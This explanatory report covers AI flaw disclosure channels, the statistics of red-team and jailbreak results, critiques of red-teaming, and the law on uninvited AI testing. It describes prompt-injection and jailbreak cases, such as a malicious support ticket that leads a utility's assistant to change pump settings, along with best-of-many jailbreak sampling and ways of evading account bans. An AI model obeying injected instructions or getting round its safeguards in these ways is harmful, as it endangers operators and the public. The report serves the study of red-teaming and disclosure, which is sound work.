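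| How can others repeat it? | The exact ticket and settings; it worked in 6 of 50 tries, and 50 ordinary tickets had no such effect |
| Who else might have the flaw? | Other products that use the same model to read outsiders' text |
| Is it public? | No; the tester plans to publish after 90 days |

The form also asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime.

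Reporting the same flaw to a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). FLARE-AI is meant to replace those separate reports with one submission, but when it was released in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. One of its links goes to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform, where staff can review a report, alert other affected companies and assign a CVE number, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

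FLARE-AI does less than the proposed center would. It can deliver a report but cannot make a company answer, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade jailbreaks by one standard and publish how long each company took to fix them. Its collection of working attacks would make it a valuable target for hackers. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally.

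In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to process reports of software flaws. It works alongside VINCE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government had overstated what Gold Eagle could do, though it might help organizations decide what to patch first. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, is closer to the researchers' plan. It would have NIST run a voluntary reporting program and a national database for AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

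### Equipment that can't wait for a patch

A water utility often needs more than 30 days to install a patch. Suppose the manufacturer fixes the pump controller on day 60 and the hacker publishes the details on day 90. If the utility shuts the pump down for maintenance only once a year, attackers could have the details for up to 11 months before the utility installs the patch. If the manufacturer no longer supports the controller, there may never be a patch.

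The manufacturer needs to provide a temporary protection, such as a firewall rule that blocks messages exploiting the flaw or a setting that makes the equipment accept commands from only one computer. Operators should get instructions for this protection from the manufacturer or an industry organization such as WaterISAC before the hacker publishes the details. The public advisory can then describe the protection without including a working exploit.

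An early private warning may leak if thousands of utilities receive it, and many small utilities have nobody to act on it. Waiting to publish the flaw until every controller has a patch would be worse, since some controllers will never get one and attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. A fixed publication date still makes sense for infrastructure, as long as the temporary protection arrives well before it. The utility should also record when it will install the patch, because a temporary firewall rule can easily become permanent.

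### Europe's reporting deadlines

*Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosure by companies was mostly voluntary until recently. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, has made part of it a legal duty. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that organizations that support open-source projects have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the products.

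itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for a final report. For an exploited flaw, the 14 days begin when a fix or other remedy is available. If a manufacturer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using the pump controller flaw, it must send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

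Manufacturers report through a single online platform, which opened on the day the reporting duty began. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in other EU countries. It can delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons, according to the European Commission. This option matters because attackers would have reason to steal a list of flaws that are already being exploited and that manufacturers have not yet fixed.

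The 24-hour reporting deadline applies only when attackers are exploiting a flaw, so a white-hat hacker's private report does not trigger it. The act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process, but only from December 2027. For about 15 months before that, manufacturers must tell the authorities about attacks on their products but need not give hackers a way to report flaws before they are exploited.

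### Can the CVE program keep up?

Advisories, patches and security scanners use CVE numbers to refer to the same flaw. The program that issues them nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it, warned that the US government might not renew its contract. CISA extended the contract at the last minute, and CISA and MITRE had renegotiated it by March 2026, according to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's responsibility for the program into law through the annual defense bill.

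The volume of vulnerabilities is now a bigger worry for the CVE program than money. The program had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, about 260 a day, partly because of AI. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year. NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores to CVE records, has fallen behind. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that NIST had marked 29,000 backlogged records "Not Scheduled" by May.

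In September CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era", with better records, data systems and governance. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) liked the aims but doubted the details. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the figures. Tom Alrich, who works on standards for naming software, said the plan ignores the most important problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable name for the affected product. If the pump controller's record lacks this name, the water utility's scanner may not match the record to the controller, and the operators may never learn that a patch exists.

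## How much does a red-team result prove?

One successful attack proves that a system has a flaw. A failed campaign proves much less, because the testers may have tried too few times or in the wrong way. *STADS* (2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none. Statistics can still put a limit on how common an undiscovered flaw is, but the limit depends on assumptions that real attackers often break.

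### What one success proves

Red-teaming can show that an attack is possible, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes as an "existence proof". If a log shows that a malicious ticket made the water utility's assistant change a pump's settings, that finding stands however many other tickets are harmless.

The log entry shows that the attack can work, but not how often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI models in general. Repeating the attack gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. After 6 successes in 50 tickets, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 24 percent.

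The reported success also has to be real. A pump request in a log is hard to dispute, but many AI tests rely on another model to judge whether an answer was harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* collects examples of errors by these judges. One judge counted responses as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker. Others misclassified a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as harmful. The prompts can also be wrong. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, the paper found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which didn't violate the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, so answering it was not a failure.

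### The arithmetic of failed attempts

If each malicious ticket has the same chance *p* of working, and no ticket affects the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 0.5 percent of the time, the chance over 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. A tester who stops after 50 tries has a 22 percent chance of seeing it work, and will probably report that the assistant resisted the attack.

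The same formula shows what success rates a run of failures can rule out. If the true success rate were 0.1 percent, all 3,000 tries would fail about 5 percent of the time. So after 3,000 failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1 percent. When every try fails, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives approximately this upper limit.

| Tries, all failed | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 tries at that rate |
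|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Almost certain |
| 300 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Even at a success rate of 0.1 percent per ticket, an attacker who filed ten tickets a day would have a 97 percent chance of changing a pump within a year.

AI companies have a larger version of this problem, because users send a popular model far more messages than any test can include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a partial solution. The researchers estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, track how the highest probability rises as they add questions, and extend the trend. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. But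 the trend holds only if later questions resemble the earlier ones, and attackers will try to write different kinds of questions.

### Why real attackers don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but people learn from failed attempts, so their chances improve. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, all four successes came in the last two days. A maximum success rate calculated from the first five days would have been much too low for those last two.

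Attackers also build on what others have learned. After the spring 2025 contest on Gray Swan's Arena, the organizers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that one attack per target behavior succeeded for 20 to 60 percent of the behaviors, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behavior, most models failed on nearly all the behaviors. A supplier could therefore truthfully report that its assistant resisted 3,000 attacks from an old list, even if ten better attacks would be enough to break it.

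Repetition can also help an attacker less than the formula predicts. The Decoder reported a 4.7 percent success rate for one attempt on Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be more than 99 percent, but the reported figure was 63 percent. The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack on the hardest ones achieves little.

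*Comparison requires valid measurement* shows how much this unevenness matters. The researchers sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 under 49 different settings, some of which made the answers more random. On average, a single try worked about 20 percent of the time under nearly all the settings, but that average hides an effect of randomness. With more randomness, many more prompts worked at least once in 49 tries, because prompts that had never worked now had a small chance of working.

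A run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate only for similar attacks by similar attackers on the same version of the model. When the company updates the model, testers have to start counting again.

### Estimating flaws from two teams

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the frogs in the pond. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed using this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of security flaws.

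Suppose two teams test the water utility's software separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, the total is 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). The two lists together contain 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. A correction that Geer recommends for small samples lowers the estimated total to 97.

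| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Every flaw is equally easy to find | Both teams find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones | Too low |
| The teams' finds are unrelated | They use the same tools and find the same flaws | Too low |
| | They specialize in different kinds of flaw | Too high |
| The software stays the same | The owner fixes some of the first team's flaws before the second team starts | Too high |
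| The teams agree on what counts as one flaw | They describe the same flaw differently, and nobody notices the match | Too high |

These errors can be large. With 24 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be 50, and the utility would think it had only four left to find. With three in common, the estimate would be 400.

Specialization is a particular problem when one of the "teams" is an AI model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, compared AI models with Snyk's own scanner, which checks code against known patterns of error. Of the flaws the scanner reported, Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection, which lets outsiders run commands on a database, but none that involved sending data over an insecure connection. Because the comparison used only the scanner's results as its list of flaws, it can't show what the scanner missed. Still, a small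 overlap between two such tools may mean only that they detect different kinds of flaws.

Geer describes a partial remedy from Vander Wiel and Votta's 1993 study of design reviews. The owner groups flaws that are similarly hard to find and makes a separate estimate for each group. This works only if every group includes some flaws that more than one reviewer found. Geer also suggests hiring three or more firms to test the same target independently, which few small utilities could afford.

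A company that runs repeated bug bounties can estimate how many flaws it started with from the decline in finds. Suppose hunters find 78 flaws in one round, the company fixes them all, and a second round with equal effort finds 57. The number of finds fell by 27 percent, so the first round probably removed 27 percent of the flaws, which implies about 290 at the start. This works only if hunters try equally hard both times. Hunters often leave a program as it ages, which would reduce the number of finds even if many flaws remained.

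Some researchers doubt there is a fixed total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities. If so, the estimate of 100 is best read as the number of flaws teams like these could find with similar effort.

### Estimating flaws from repeated reports

A company can also estimate from a single pool of reports how many of the next ones will describe new flaws. Suppose it receives 200 valid reports, and 60 of them describe flaws that nobody else reported. Dividing 60 by 200 gives the Good-Turing estimate that about 30 percent of the next reports will describe a new flaw. The reasoning is that if many reports describe flaws seen only once, there are probably many others that nobody has seen. The share of reports that describe new flaws should fall as more come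 in.

*STADS* applies this to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of altered inputs to see whether any of them crash it. A fuzzer tested an image-reading library for 12 hours without a crash. Of the 63.6 million inputs, 447 each took a route through the code that no other input took. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore about 7 in a million, which also limits the chance that it would expose a new kind of crash. After 24 hours, the estimate was below 1 in a million.

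These figures apply only to the same fuzzer starting from the same files. A person who knows where programmers make mistakes might crash the library on the first try. Estimates of the total number of possible routes are also less stable than estimates of the next find. At 12 hours, a related formula implied a total of about 6,370. After a week of fuzzing, the estimate was 5,408.

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to ordinary users. If each report is a random user running into a flaw, the 30 percent is a cautious estimate of the chance that the next such encounter involves an unknown flaw. The paper calls it an upper bound because it is too high on average. But in a simulation of 20 equally common flaws, 25 reports gave an estimate at or above the true value only 53 percent of the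 time, so a single small batch of reports doesn't give a company a safe maximum.

The method also needs a record of every encounter, such as automatic crash reports. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, it fails on a list with one entry per flaw, because every flaw then looks as if only one person found it. Bug bounties produce nearly that kind of list. They pay only the first reporter, so hunters have little reason to report a flaw they think someone else has found, and repairs prevent further reports. Because Chromium's records contain few repeat reports, the method would overestimate the number of unknown flaws.

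Neither method measures how severe the flaws are. The 42 flaws that two teams missed could all be trivial, or one of them could let an attacker open every valve.

### How instructions change the result

What testers find also depends on what they are told to look for. A November 2026 paper by Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, subject, time limit and payment. Some only told testers to make the AI behave badly, and others ran to more than 500 words.

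They then tested how much the wording of instructions matters, using five sets written for human testers at Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail each. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one loss of life, and the most specific one instructions for making the poison ricin.

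This gave 45 instruction sets. The same AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the team ran each one against five models that anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 simulated attacks. Of these, 20,812 produced a usable response, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether each attack had worked.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
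| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 13.9 percent of the attacks generated from broad instructions about physical harm succeeded, compared with 5.3 percent of those generated from the version that mentioned ricin, probably because the word "ricin" triggered a refusal.

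The researchers suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge and long ones supply useful context, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may make a model refuse. A typical change in the kind of harm sought shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a change of target model, which shifted them by a factor of 1.31.

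The findings on examples and definitions are the weakest. The researchers assigned the harm and the level of detail themselves, but the examples and definitions came with the five original documents, which differ in many other ways. The team was comparing only five documents, no matter how many attacks it ran.

The study's main limit is that all its attackers were AI models, not people. The main patterns held when a leading commercial model served as the attacker and then as a target. But a definition that makes a model hesitate might help a human volunteer who isn't sure what to report. The study therefore gives good reason to publish the instructions for any automated test, and some reason to suspect that human exercises have the same problem.

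### The charge of security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "security theater" for the way companies and governments had begun to present red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI. The term means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. The paper examines 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

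All six exercises found harmful behavior, but none led the developer to hold back the model. Only three published specific examples, and none disclosed its full cost. Developers often described their fixes vaguely or not at all, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a problem had been fixed. Testers with little time kept testing for the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, and may not have tested for harder ones. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval if companies announced their tests without reporting the results.

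In every case the 2024 paper covers, red-teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the paper does not call the practice useless. The researchers also worked only from public documents, and companies may do careful work that they don't publish. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* likewise treats red-teaming as an important tool that needs improvement.

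Companies can respond to the charge by publishing their methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written at Microsoft partly in response to such doubts, describes how the company's red team classifies threats and what it learned from more than 100 products. Readers can judge whether the approach is sensible, but they can't verify the results from case studies the company chose. Anthropic went further with an early exercise on Claude, releasing all 38,961 attacks for others to reuse.

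Another reply is to use independent testers and judges. In the spring 2025 contest, experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals, so neither the entrants nor the sponsoring companies made the final decision on what counted. Independence makes a finding more believable, at least where testers' contracts let them speak freely, but it doesn't get anything fixed. According to the 2024 paper, an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

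The strongest reply is to test again after the fix. Majumdar and colleagues say that an organization should record each problem, rank it, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one. Without this, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They see red-teaming as a shared effort to find what the organization did, or failed to do, that could cause a failure in real use. A high score for clever attacks therefore doesn't show success if nobody acts on them. They also want companies to combine red-teaming with ordinary testing and to keep monitoring a system after release, because the system and the way people use it change.

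Retesting a fix can take hundreds of attempts. Suppose the water utility fixes the flaw that worked in 6 of 50 tickets, files the same ticket 50 more times and sees no successes. The true success rate could still be almost 6 percent, so the fix may only have halved it. The utility would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to show that the rate is below 1 percent. That result would apply only to the original wording, so the tester should also try new versions of the ticket. The tester should file ordinary tickets too, to check that the assistant still does its job.

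The criticism that red-teaming is for show is fair when a company says only that it has red-teamed a product, but much weaker when the company publishes its methods and retest results and lets outsiders check both.

### Why the numbers can't rank systems

People often use flaw counts, success rates and unclaimed prizes to argue that one system is safer than another. These comparisons work only if the testers of both systems put in equal effort and had equal access.

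The number of flaws found in a system depends on how hard people look. If 1,000 testers find 50 flaws in one AI assistant and 10 testers find five in another, the first may well be safer.

A jailbreak's success rate depends on how many tries count as one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported 89 percent success for a new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method got 392 responses to each harmful prompt and kept the best, while the older one got a single response. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1 percent of the time will succeed at least once 98 percent of the time. For the paper, researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each. At least one try worked for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88 percent on the same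 model, although with a different judge.

Errors by the judge can create a difference between systems where none exists. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge correctly judges about 80 percent of each system's answers. Its errors are mostly missed failures for one system and mostly false alarms for the other, so their measured failure rates are 46 and 60 percent.

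Results also depend on access and timing. At DEF CON in 2023, only some models ran behind extra filters. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, and the organizers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then the entrants had probably practiced on other models for weeks.

An unclaimed prize is the hardest result to interpret. The system may be strong, few people may have tried, or skilled bug hunters may have disliked the terms or been able to earn more elsewhere. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty in 2024 is more informative than most, because Anthropic published how many people tried and for how long. Even with those figures, readers need to know how useful the system was, because nobody could win a prize for breaking a chatbot that refused everything.

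To rank systems fairly, evaluators would have to give every system the same tasks, number of tries and access, assign testers to systems at random, and check the judge's errors on each system separately. CISA's paired tests of a government organization and a water utility were useful largely because the red team used nearly the same methods on both.

### What a report must state

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 for four things in every red-teaming report: the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. Their 2026 paper adds the instructions, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* adds a precise definition of success and the judge's error rate. Before relying on a result, a reader should be able to find:

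- the exact system, including its version, settings and filters, and the date of the test
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong
- who the testers were, who chose and paid them, what access they had, and how many hours they worked
- the instructions they received, or a description if the wording is too dangerous to publish
- the number of attempts as well as successes, and whether one "attempt" means one try or the best of many
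- which risks nobody tested
- what the owner fixed, and how many new attempts the retest included
- what the report leaves out, and why

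## When is uninvited testing legal?

Testers who work under a contract or a bug bounty have the owner's permission. Many findings about AI come from people who test without permission. How the law treats these people depends on what they test, how they test it and where they live.

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company's chatbot gives worse advice about renting a home to people with foreign-sounding names. She opens an account, accepts the terms of service and sends thousands of questions that differ only in the name. When the chatbot refuses to answer some, she tries jailbreaks. She means no harm, but she could lose her account, be sued or, in the worst case, be charged with a crime.

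### A banned account and a broken contract

An AI company can close a tester's account as soon as it notices her jailbreaks, without a court's approval. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI developers in early 2024. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement.

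In one case, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney had what he and a coauthor called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without a warning or a refund. Such losses soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and it is hard to open a new account when a company also blocks the user's credit card and email address. Southen opened two more accounts and finished the project.

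The researcher also made a contract when she accepted the terms, and the company could sue her for breaking it. It would usually have to show that the breach cost it money, which is hard if the only result is an embarrassing paper. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. After Southen's first results, Midjourney added a warning that users who tried to violate others' intellectual property could face legal action or a permanent ban.

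Longpre and colleagues argue that such terms deter research. Some researchers choose milder topics, share their findings only with close contacts, or wait to see what happens to someone else. Many test models such as Meta's Llama, which they can run on their own computers without an account. Longpre's group drew this evidence from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. They acknowledge that it leaves out people who were deterred altogether, so it can't show how much research never took place.

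### What the companies allow

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. OpenAI's terms in force that year barred users from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's barred jailbreaking to get harmful outputs without its prior authorization, and Google's barred getting around safety filters but allowed for exceptions on educational or scientific grounds.

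Most companies treat security research more generously. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* describes Anthropic's disclosure policy as covering people who test solely to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than they need to prove it. They must coordinate with Anthropic before publishing. OpenAI selects outside red-teamers by application and assigns their work, which for some takes only five to ten hours a year.

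OpenAI and Anthropic now run bounties for certain jailbreaks, but none of them pays for a study of rental advice. So the researcher would have to ask for permission or take the legal risk of testing without it.

### Does a jailbreak break copyright law?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright also covers software, so the ban can affect people who test it. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but a study of bias may not qualify.

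In the 2024 round, researchers and security companies requested an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI, including bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section, the US telecommunications agency NTIA and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research. Opponents included the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, which feared the exemption would cover any disc player or television containing AI.

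The Office refused in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably doesn't infringe copyright, but concludes that section 1201 isn't what prevents it. The Office examined the techniques that researchers had described:

| What the researcher does | The Office's view under section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, because she uses a valid login. Hacking the login system could be. |
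| Waits longer between requests to stay under a usage limit | Closer to obeying the limit than to evading it |
| Switches internet addresses to avoid a limit | Apparently not circumvention, though the Office had little evidence |
| Writes a jailbreak prompt | Probably not circumvention. The safeguards don't work as a lock, and the system seems to process the prompt like any other. |
| Trains the model further, which weakens its safeguards | Unlikely to be circumvention |

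The Office also reasoned that companies could still ban researchers if section 1201 did not exist. It answered the exemption's supporters by quoting Longpre and colleagues, who acknowledge in their safe harbor paper that legal protection alone doesn't stop suspensions. Supporters had also cited a jailbreak study that left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because Baidu, Ernie's maker, suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The Office replied that this showed the effect of Baidu's controls, not of US copyright law.

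That reply is fair, but the Office's standard is hard to meet, because someone who drops a project for fear of a lawsuit rarely publishes a paper about it. A researcher may also worry about both a ban and a lawsuit, so removing one of the threats could still help.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, as saying the refusal was not a judgment on the policy behind the research. In practice, the Office's reasoning gave researchers much of what they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that a researcher threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak can now cite that reasoning in reply. But it protects researchers less than an exemption would, because a court could interpret the law differently.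 Breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office announced on October 28 that it intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and needs a full review. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the renewal requests, so that protection should continue. The Office has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

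### When does testing become hacking?

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they were given. For decades, lawyers disagreed over whether someone who broke a website's terms of service had exceeded their access and so committed a federal crime.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant was paid to search a license plate database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper reason. It left open whether a contract can make an area off-limits or only a technical barrier can.

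In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice gave its own prosecutors a policy on when uninvited testing is legal. The policy is section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for government lawyers, and its text was unchanged in May 2026. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a service open to the public. For that charge, the computer's code or settings normally have to separate the forbidden area from the areas the person may use, as they separate one user's account from another's.

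The policy also tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research and intended to. The research must meet three conditions:

- The tester accesses the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The tester works in a way designed to avoid harming anyone.
- The tester uses the findings mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

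The U.S. announcement *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* warns that calling something research is "not a free pass" and gives the example of finding flaws in order to extort the owner.

The researcher's questions about renting would probably not lead to a federal charge, because she has an account and the chatbot answers any customer. If a prompt gave her access to another customer's stored conversations, she would need the protection for good-faith research, and it is unclear whether a study of bias qualifies as security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI.

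Opening a new account after a ban is also riskier under this law than under copyright law. The U.S. Department of Justice treats a person as unauthorized once the owner has clearly withdrawn permission, for example in a written demand to stop that the person has received and understood. Continuing under new accounts, as Southen did, probably doesn't violate section 1201, but it could support a hacking charge if the company's notice was clear enough.

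### Why a charging policy is not a safe harbor

The 2022 policy is an instruction from the Justice Department to its own lawyers. It doesn't change what Congress made illegal, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their states' own hacking laws.

The Justice Department's policy doesn't bind companies either. The CFAA carries civil as well as criminal penalties, as Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* points out, so a company can sue someone prosecutors have decided not to charge. The company usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also warned of civil liability in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022).

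Even a federal defendant can't enforce the policy in court, because by its own terms it creates no legal rights. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* questions how much it changes in practice, and Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* notes that the department's informal position was already not to charge good-faith researchers. The policy is useful mainly because researchers can know in advance what federal prosecutors are likely to do.

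When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's experiments on its models amounted to hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues. Unlike the newspaper, a graduate student facing that accusation probably couldn't afford to answer it in court.

### Personal data and illegal images

Suppose one of the researcher's prompts makes the chatbot reveal a stranger's name and phone number. If the researcher lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply as soon as she stores or analyzes them, and she will need a lawful reason to do so. Her good intentions toward the company aren't enough on their own, because the data belongs to neither her nor the company.

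A tester whose prompt makes an AI system reveal a stranger's data should stop the test, report the leak and delete her copies, as the rules proposed by Longpre and colleagues require. Deleting everything immediately could leave her with no proof, so her report should record the prompt and the type of data that appeared, without the stranger's details.

The company may also have a legal problem, since it is sometimes unclear whether it has to report a tester's access as a data breach. HackerOne argues that authorizing good-faith research in advance may help a company show that the access was not a reportable breach, because many privacy laws distinguish between authorized and unauthorized access.

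In some places it is a crime to knowingly get a model to generate certain images, whatever the purpose and even if the company consents. Longpre and colleagues want governments to publish guidance on testing for such images and, where appropriate, to protect testers by law.

### Protection by statute

Belgium and Portugal have gone further than the Justice Department by writing protection for uninvited testers into law. In both countries, testers who meet the law's conditions do not commit a hacking offense.

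| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Law of April 26, 2024, in force since October 2024; it replaced a version from 2023 | Decree-Law 125/2025, in force since April 2026 |
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or cause harm | Only to find flaws the tester didn't create and improve security by reporting them; no profit beyond normal professional pay |
| Methods | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | Only what is necessary; no disruption, phishing, password theft or malware |
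| Reporting | First notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours, full report within 72 hours | Immediate report to the owner and the national cybersecurity center |
| Afterwards | No publication without the center's agreement | Keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the fix |

A Belgian tester can check these conditions before starting, whereas an American has to guess how a prosecutor will judge intent. But the Belgian conditions are demanding. Testers must send the first notice within 24 hours of finding a flaw, even on a weekend, and unless the center agrees, they can't threaten to publish the flaw to hurry a slow company.

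Both laws cover only vulnerabilities in computer systems, so a chatbot's biased rental advice may not qualify. They also don't protect a tester from another country's law, so a researcher in Lisbon who attacks a server in Virginia may have a defense in Portugal but none in the United States.

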